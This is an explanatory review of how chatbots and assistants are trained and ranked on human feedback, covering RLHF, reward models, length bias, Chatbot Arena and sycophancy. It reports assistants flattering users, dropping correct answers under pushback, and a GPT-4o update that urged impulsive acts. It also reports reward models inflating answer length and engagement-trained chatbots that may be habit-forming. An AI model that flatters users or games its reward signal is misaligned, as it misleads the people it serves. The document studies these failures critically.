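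To check this feedback, Meta had three crowdworkers judge a sample of the messages that users had marked. *BlenderBot 3* reports that the crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes, but a message counted as disliked if any one of the three disliked it. If the three judged independently, a single crowdworker would have disliked only about 41% of the messages that users disliked, and about 11% of those that users liked. The feedback would then be informative, but one person's dislike would not reliably predict another's.

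Some users also tried to cause trouble. Crowdworkers judged 31% of a sample of users' messages to be bad, and 42% of the bad ones to be rude or inappropriate. Meta's researchers tested ways of filtering out such users on a benchmark where half the contributors were trolls. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 31%. The best filter, which considered each person's whole record as well as single messages, cut it to 12%. Knowing exactly who the trolls were would have cut it to 8%.

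In a separate experiment at Meta, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) compared ways of learning from feedback. For *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, they collected more than 14,000 conversations in which crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with tasks such as finding recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. After each reply, the crowdworkers said whether they were satisfied. If not, they could explain what was wrong, suggest a better search query, point to a useful search result or write a better reply.

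The researchers trained a reward model on answers about whether people were satisfied, and used it to rank candidate replies. They cited LaMDA as one of the earlier systems that had done this. They also tried DIRECTOR, a network that predicts how likely each token it generates is and whether that token belongs in a reply people would approve of. The table shows how two chatbots that searched the internet, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, performed with different kinds of feedback. New workers judged each reply and gave the whole conversation a score out of 5.

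| Training | BlenderBot 2: good replies | BlenderBot 2: final score | SeeKeR: good replies | SeeKeR: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 3.09 | 49.3% | 3.52 |
| Reward model ranks replies | 36.1% | 3.00 | 53.7% | 3.55 |
| DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 3.07 | 55.5% | 3.48 |
| Corrected searches and sources | 42.0% | 3.35 | 56.7% | 3.64 |
| DIRECTOR and corrections | 47.0% | 3.38 | 59.1% | 3.73 |

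Training only on whether people were satisfied produced more good replies but hardly changed the final scores, so better individual replies don't guarantee that people will rate the whole conversation more highly. Training on corrections improved both, probably because the chatbot could learn from them what to do differently.

Meta trained the first public version of BlenderBot 3 on the crowdworkers' corrections but not on the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it planned to use for later versions.

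### Rewarding replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional people. It used no explicit judgments for most of its training. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), the reward model learned from what users did next. The researchers list ACUTE-Eval among the traditional ways of judging chatbots, but argue that asking people is expensive and subjective. They credit InstructGPT, an OpenAI assistant discussed below, as the inspiration for their training method.

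Their main label for a reply was

y = 1 if the user sent at least K more messages, and 0 otherwise.

One labeling method treated the last two replies (K = 2) before a user left as failures and all earlier ones as successes. Another treated a reply as a success unless the user pressed the button to get a different one. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies each time, and the reward model picked the one it scored as most likely to succeed.

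Irvine and colleagues then assigned new users at random to chatbots with different reward models, or with none, and followed the users for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
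| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 users in 100 would otherwise have been active on day 30, a gain of 30.3% raises that to about 13. Each figure for returning users is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points.

Conversation length and return visits both measure engagement, but they aren't interchangeable. The model that predicted whether users would keep talking lengthened conversations most but did least to bring people back. Someone may stay in a conversation because they keep having to correct the chatbot, or leave a good one because it has answered their question.

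Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by about 3%, even though the replies were no worse. Star ratings were less useful for training than conversation length, partly because users gave the top rating to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error.

Each tenfold increase in the number of replies labelled with user behaviour, up to 24 million, raised the gain in conversation length by about 11 percentage points, whereas making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5. This is a strong commercial argument for using behaviour as the label, because users produce it for free.

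According to the paper's abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in its detailed results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The text also has an "X" in several places where a number should be. The comparisons between reward models are still credible because assignment was random.

Training for conversation length faces the earlier objection that length reflects how habit-forming a chatbot is. Nobody in Chai's experiment said which chatbot they preferred, so the experiment can't distinguish a better companion from a more habit-forming one.

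### Turning choices into scores

LaMDA's and Chai's reward models predict labels for one reply at a time. When people choose between two replies instead, developers need a way to turn the choices into scores. The usual answer is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a judge prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

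This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and the chance approaches 100% as A pulls further ahead. Solving for the difference gives

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)).

When judges preferred BlenderBot to Meena by 75% to 25%, the gap was ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. A 90% win rate would give ln 9, or about 2.20, which is twice as large.

To train a reward model, developers show it pairs of replies along with the judge's choice. Training reduces

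loss = −ln P(the reply the judge chose beats the other one).

If the model scores A 1.10 higher than B, the loss is 0.29 when the judge prefers A and 1.39 when the judge prefers B. In the second case, training narrows the gap. If judges choose A over B three times out of four, the average loss is lowest when the gap is 1.10.

Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. A high score, like a high win rate, therefore doesn't show that a reply is good.

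The formula also assumes that a single number can represent how good each reply or chatbot is. The PersonaChat results from Li and colleagues offer a rough test of this assumption. Lost in Conversation won 35% of its comparisons with humans, and the version of See and colleagues' chatbot that used rarer words won 48%. From those figures, Bradley–Terry predicts that Lost in Conversation should win about 37% of its comparisons with the other chatbot, but it won 52%. Some of the difference may be due to chance, but one score per chatbot can't represent strengths that show only against certain opponents, or a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

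### From simulated robots to assistants

InstructGPT was a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that had learned to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained it in three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The examples covered about 13,000 prompts, many of which customers had submitted.
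2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons.
3. InstructGPT wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model.

Developers usually call the last two steps reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In tests, judges preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.7. When the researchers gave GPT-3 some examples of good answers to work from, the figure fell to 71%, a gap of about 0.9. Judges even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

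Ouyang and colleagues trace the method to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Other researchers then applied it to writing summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues say they followed those researchers' method.

ACUTE-Eval can't have been the origin of this training method, since Li and colleagues published it two years after the work on robots and games. Ouyang and colleagues also don't mention ACUTE-Eval or SSA in their account of the research they built on. They cite LaMDA as an example of a large language model, not as the source of their training method. In InstructGPT's case, then, choosing the better answer only resembles choosing the better chatbot.

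A documented link with chatbots comes from research on training them. Ouyang and colleagues name three dialogue projects from 2019 among those that had already used human feedback as a reward. One, the "self-feeding chatbot", learned from whether people's replies suggested they were satisfied.

Anthropic used a similar method for its assistant. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they updated both the reward model and the assistant about once a week with fresh judgments. These updates matter because the reward model learns from replies that judges have seen, and the assistant starts to write different ones as it changes.

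They also found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities had moved from their starting values. Doubling the gain in reward therefore requires about four times the divergence.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, explains that the judges saw a prompt with two replies and picked the more helpful or the more harmless one, depending on the task. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web before replying. Its training also used human judgments of its replies.

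Anthropic's method of choosing between two replies resembles ACUTE-Eval, but it is even closer to the pairwise per-turn comparisons that Smith and colleagues tested on chatbots. The likeness isn't evidence of borrowing, because picking the better of two options is such a simple idea that several groups could easily have arrived at it separately.

### One reply at a time

ACUTE-Eval judges compare whole dialogues, whereas judges in most assistant training compare single replies. Comparing single replies is cheaper and makes it clear which reply the judgment applies to, but some faults are hard to see in a single reply.

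For example, BlenderBot often asks about hobbies. If judges who each saw that question once preferred it, a reward model would learn to score it highly, and the chatbot trained on those scores would then ask everyone about their hobbies.

Whether a judge notices other faults depends on how much of the conversation they see. A judge can notice that a reply contradicts or repeats earlier turns only if the context includes them, so these faults don't show up when the context is a single message. Even with the full context, the judge doesn't see the turns that follow the reply. A question about someone's budget could lead to much better travel advice two turns later, yet lose to a reply that immediately recommends a hotel.

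Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) say in *TURNWISE* that published recipes for training open language models still rely mainly on single-turn data, meaning one request and one answer. To measure the effect, they took requests from an existing test and put up to seven related requests, with answers, before each one. A language-model judge then compared a model's answer in the conversation with the same model's answer to the request alone. If the conversation made no difference, each answer should win half the time.

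| Model | Wins for the answer given in conversation |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% |

Most models did worse in conversation. Each was compared with itself, so a lack of general ability can't explain the difference. Olmo, whose training data is public, had some of the lowest scores.

Graf and colleagues then gave a partly trained version of Olmo 3 7B another 10,000 artificial conversations. Its win rate against its own single-turn answers rose from 30.1% to 42.9%. When they instead added the conversations during preference training, the win rate rose from 35.0% to 41.2%, and with 20,000 conversations of two kinds it reached 44.2%. This is good evidence that a shortage of conversations in training caused part of the gap. However, many of the training conversations had the same form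 as the test, a series of related requests ending in an existing one, so some of the gain may come from practice with that form.

For each preference pair in this experiment, Graf and colleagues simply labelled a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's. Preference training can therefore proceed without human judges comparing the replies.

The test is also fairly easy. Every request makes sense on its own, so the model never has to remember earlier turns, and GPT-4 wrote all the earlier answers, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. The test therefore can't show whether a model repeats itself or contradicts what it said five turns ago.

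### Company, help and rules

The question put to judges matters as much as the material they see.

| System | What was judged | Question or signal |
|---|---|---|
| ACUTE-Eval | Two whole dialogues | Which speaker would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation? |
| LaMDA | One reply in its context | Is it sensible, specific and interesting? Does it violate a safety objective? |
| InstructGPT | Several answers to one prompt | Which answer do you prefer? |
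| Anthropic's assistant | Two replies to one prompt | Which is more helpful? In a separate task, which is more harmless? |
| Sparrow | Replies in a dialogue | Which is better? Does it break a particular rule? |
| Chai | One reply in its context | Did the user keep talking, or ask for another reply? |

Judges answer "Who would you prefer to talk to?" from their own taste, so nobody can tell them they are wrong. When they are asked "Which is more helpful?", the answer depends on somebody's purpose, which they may have to guess. Many of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers, but contractors ranked the answers. A contractor can easily see that one answer is clearer but may not know which one would have solved the customer's problem.

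In addition, only 8.4% of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data were chat, while 45.6% asked the model to write something. A reward model trained on them therefore had far more examples of useful text than of engaging conversation.

Asking judges whether a reply breaks a rule is narrower than asking them which of two replies is better. If judges say that a reply encourages violence, developers know what to fix, whereas a reply can lose a comparison for many reasons. But a reply can follow every rule and still be useless. A refusal to answer, for example, is usually harmless but rarely helpful. Anthropic collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, which let its researchers train one assistant for helpfulness alone and another for both.

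Skantze and Doğruöz point out that a chatbot trained with RLHF learns behaviour specific to the instructions its raters received. When they asked ChatGPT about its favourite sport in 2023, it said that, as a language model, it had no personal preferences. BlenderBot tended to claim the same tastes as its partner. ChatGPT was presumably a better assistant than conversational companion, and they suggest that perhaps it shouldn't count as an open-domain chatbot.

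Meta's researchers compared chatbots from the two traditions directly by asking BlenderBot 3 and InstructGPT about recent news. Judges found BlenderBot 3's answers more specific in 76% of comparisons, but InstructGPT's more sensible in 57%. They were evenly split on which was more interesting. InstructGPT, which couldn't search the web, more often replied that it hadn't heard anything about the subject lately. BlenderBot 3 gave more information because it copied from search results, some of which were wrong or out of date.

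## What preference-trained assistants were rewarded for

BlenderBot's judges preferred longer replies, and BlenderBot tended to agree with whoever it was talking to. Assistants trained on preferences mostly answer questions and write text instead of making small talk, but they also tend to give long replies and agree with the user. Researchers have found that a confident tone makes an assistant's errors harder for judges to notice.

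### Longer answers

By 2023, several groups had noticed that language models wrote longer answers after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length alone. They trained small assistants on three sets of preferences. In the first, people had compared answers to general questions. In the second, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical forum. In the third, a language model had written both replies to a message, with instructions that made one better.

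The researchers sorted the answers into groups of similar length, each 20 tokens wide, and checked how much the reward had risen within each group. They also ran the training again without a reward model, using the formula

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length. For the general questions L was 156 tokens, so an answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5 and one of 156 tokens earned 1, however good or bad it was.

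| | General questions | Technical forum | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human judges | Upvotes | Language model |
| Average length before and after RLHF | 100 and 230 tokens | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the untrained version, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins, length formula only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
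| Wins, picking the longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. However, language models judged these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may also be biased towards long answers.

A simple preference for longer answers, among people or simulated judges, doesn't explain these results. On the general questions, the assistant trained with the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers gave 141 tokens and won 48%. The training must therefore have changed something besides length. The researchers suspect that the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented it from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description instead. Without that penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and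 won only 53%.

The judges only slightly favoured longer answers, but on the general questions the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. A reward model can therefore turn a slight preference among judges into a strong one, and training then pushes the assistant further in the same direction.

### Correcting votes for style

Length also affects how people rank finished assistants. Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, asks users to vote between anonymous models and turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, calls it one of the most influential rankings of language models and says that billions of dollars of investment now depend partly on such scores.

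In August 2024, the Arena's researchers began to correct the scores for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how they added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula. For length alone, it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γz))),

where z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and γ measures how much voters favour the longer answer. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token difference matter more between short answers. It gives a z of 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

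In an invented example, γ is 1 and model A's answers are always three times as long as model B's, so z is 0.5. If A wins 60% of the votes, the total gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Length contributes 0.5 to that gap, so A's score is about 0.09 lower than B's. If their answers were the same length, we would expect A to win about 48% of the time.

The real correction also adjusts for headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. With this correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose and tied for first place on difficult prompts.

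Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that the correction can take away credit a model has earned. An answer that explains its reasoning will often be both longer and better, and voting data can't show whether people preferred it for its length or its quality. The corrected ranking is a useful check on the original, but it doesn't measure substance alone.

Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the correction to emojis and tone. They used a language model to sort answers from very negative to very positive. Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% to 46%, perhaps because some users had asked the model to insult them. As with length, a model that sounds cheerful may also give better answers, so the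 figures don't isolate the effect of tone.

Arena now ranks images, code and agents as well as text, and reports that it had collected more than 82 million votes by 2026 (Arena, 2026). It has kept publishing style-corrected results for text. A staff member updated them by hand after a user pointed out that a recent model was missing (andreferretti, *Text style control is out of sync*).

### Two versions of Llama 4

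When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on the Arena (Willison reproduces the announcement). The version people could download was different.

After users asked questions, the Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. In a statement that Willison quotes, they said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human preferences. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The operators then tested the released version, and The Decoder reported that it ranked 32nd on 12 April.

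Meta did include the word "Experimental" in the submitted model's name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. Meta said it was experimenting with many variants.

The fall to 32nd place can't be attributed entirely to emoticons, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. But style seems to explain part of it, since the experimental version also lost places when Chen and colleagues corrected for style and tone. Ranks can also exaggerate the drop, because many scores on the list were close together.

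A company can also raise its Arena score without tuning its model to voters' tastes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates companies that tested several versions privately and reported scores selectively. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and random error moves each score by about 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. A 15-point lead on the chess scale means winning only 52% of comparisons, but it can change the ranking when many models are close.

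The Arena said in April 2025 that it would update its policies. A year later, its rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allow only models that are generally available to the public. This excludes private versions, but a company can still tune its public model to win votes.

### Confidence and factual errors

BlenderBot's judges rarely had reason to check facts, but people who judge an assistant's answers often have reason to and may not succeed. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how well people check facts in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models.

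One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts for overall quality from 1 to 5, and other workers marked whether each text had any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the source material lowered it much less, so both can be hard to detect from an overall score.

The researchers then had models write 1,500 more texts, some with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. They carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error and compared the results with the crowdworkers' answers. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in the authoritative texts. They thought the unsure texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Unsure texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

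The comparison excludes refusals, which matters because the instruction to sound unsure raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers also concede that their labels aren't strictly unbiased, since they did the checking themselves.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality, but they can't tell whether judges reward a confident tone or better texts also sound more confident. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts people rated equally highly. This is weak evidence that preference training makes models sound more confident, because it comes from one model that also differed from the others in size and data.

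Hosking and colleagues counted it as an error if a model gave opinions or acted as if it were a person, as BlenderBot had when it claimed to own a dog. The newer models they tested did this too rarely to affect the overall scores.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

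To see whether human preferences encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from the data that Anthropic had collected to train its assistant. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model then predicted which reply people had chosen:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ αᵢφᵢ)).

Here φᵢ is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the weight of that feature. The model predicted 71% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a much larger reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

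The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions and tested whether the reward model behind Claude 2 would score a reply that endorsed the mistake higher than one that corrected it. The sycophantic reply scored higher 95% of the time when the correction gave no explanation, but it was also the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, and it did so slightly more than half the time even on the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95% may therefore reflect a preference for detail.

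Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They had no internet access and didn't hold the mistaken belief themselves, so their errors show how a persuasive argument can mislead a neutral reader, not how much people enjoy being agreed with.

Agreement is also often appropriate, since a good assistant should confirm a true statement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's verdicts matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows results for Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which contains judgments from people in five countries.

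| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin for agreement, all claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

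The datasets differ partly because the two replies differed more often in some than in others. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That fits Anthropic's data better than Chatbot Arena's, where voters favoured agreement even more when a user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid than when a factual claim was valid. The 23.4 figure could be imprecise, because a category needed only a little over 100 comparisons to be reported, but a margin that large is hard to dismiss.

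A small overall preference could also grow in training, as the preference for length did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train an assistant on these preferences, so their results don't show whether it would. They cite a study by Cheng and colleagues of four preference datasets, in which preferred replies were also slightly more sycophantic. They also cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who showed that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Warmth was one of the qualities BlenderBot's extra training was meant to provide.

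### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the company had trained the update. Reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. It believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

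OpenAI described this as an early assessment. Other changes involved memory and more recent data, and the company didn't publish a test that removed the changes one at a time. Based on this account, thumbs-up ratings probably contributed to the problem, but it's unclear how much.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, which didn't measure sycophancy specifically, and a trial with a small number of users. The users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that they liked the new version. But OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings of the same kind were poor evidence that the training had gone well. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

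OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was generally true. In a related test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a paragraph about an invented user just before a message written for that user. The rate of inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points on average. It rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different user made little difference.

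### Human taste or a shared method?

BlenderBot's judges and the people who train assistants both choose between two pieces of text, and both seem to prefer longer text. People could easily bring the same tastes to any task in which they choose the better text, and the documented origins of RLHF lie mainly outside chatbot evaluation. The similarity therefore does not show that assistants inherited these biases from chatbot evaluation.

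In Singhal and colleagues' dialogue data, the preferences came from a language model rather than human judges, but the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.67 with length. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed to it.

A language-model judge can also introduce sycophancy through its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring rules for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the rules for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small model with each set of rules, and another with rules that favoured the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rules, 36.9% with the opposite rules and 37.9%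 with a neutral judge. For all 20 values, the original rules led to more inappropriate agreement than the opposite rules. But the researchers had picked these values because they expected them to encourage agreement, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects.

The judging method seems to affect how strong a bias becomes. In Smith and colleagues' tests of BlenderBot, people favoured longer replies in both separate ratings and side-by-side comparisons, but much more strongly in the comparisons.

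Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the differences between the three datasets they compared may reflect what judges were asked to do. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request, Arena users voted on answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment was designed to capture diverse values. But the judges, prompts and replies also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the task.

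A better experiment would use one set of replies in which length, confidence and agreement vary independently. Crowdworkers, ordinary users and experts would all judge them, with some members of each group rating single replies and others comparing pairs. If longer replies had the same advantage under both methods, the preference would come from the judges. If the same kind of judge favoured them only in side-by-side comparisons, it would come from the method. Training an assistant on each group's judgments would then show which preferences grow stronger.

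Even a clear effect of the method wouldn't prove that assistants inherited it from chatbots. Only the developers' records could settle that.

### What the remedies achieve

Balancing the training data can remove a reward model's preference for length, but sometimes makes the model much less accurate. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on data in which the longer response won as often as the shorter one. On the general questions, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. This suggests that the model had mostly learned to reward length. On the dialogues, balancing hardly reduced the correlation. Another change to the reward model's training roughly halved the correlation on the general questions, to 0.35, without reducing accuracy.

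The researchers also tried to control length during reinforcement learning. Rescaling the rewards on the general questions cut answers from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers won 49% of comparisons with those from ordinary RLHF. The same method worked less well on the dialogues, where it shortened replies only from 94 tokens to 82, and they won 41% of comparisons.

In the newer paper *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs designed to separate the quality of the content from its length. The BlenderBot experiments lacked pairs of this kind.

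Asking about each quality separately makes judges consider factual errors, but doesn't ensure that they find them. Hosking and colleagues paired some requests with text that a model had written for a different request. This made the text irrelevant without making it any less true, yet crowdworkers also marked it down for factual errors. Judges who think poorly of a text for one reason seem to rate it lower on unrelated qualities too. More knowledgeable judges with time to check could help, but they would cost more.

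Better judgments could reduce sycophancy considerably. Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 deliberately sycophantic replies to each misconception and used different judges to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred truthful replies chose a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful reply. Adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scored also helped, but much less than the ideal judge.

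After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to give its testers' impressions more weight, even when user trials look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Neither account reports how well these changes worked.

Following users for longer would reveal faults that a single vote can't, such as stock phrases that become tiresome after a week. But training on long-term satisfaction could still reward flattery if people keep enjoying it. Chai's experiment showed which chatbots users returned to, but not whether returning benefited them.

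Researchers have to measure what happens after a conversation, because a preference vote doesn't record it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues titled *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. A user who has just quarrelled with a friend might sincerely prefer the assistant that takes their side. The vote would record that preference accurately, but not whether the user later apologised.
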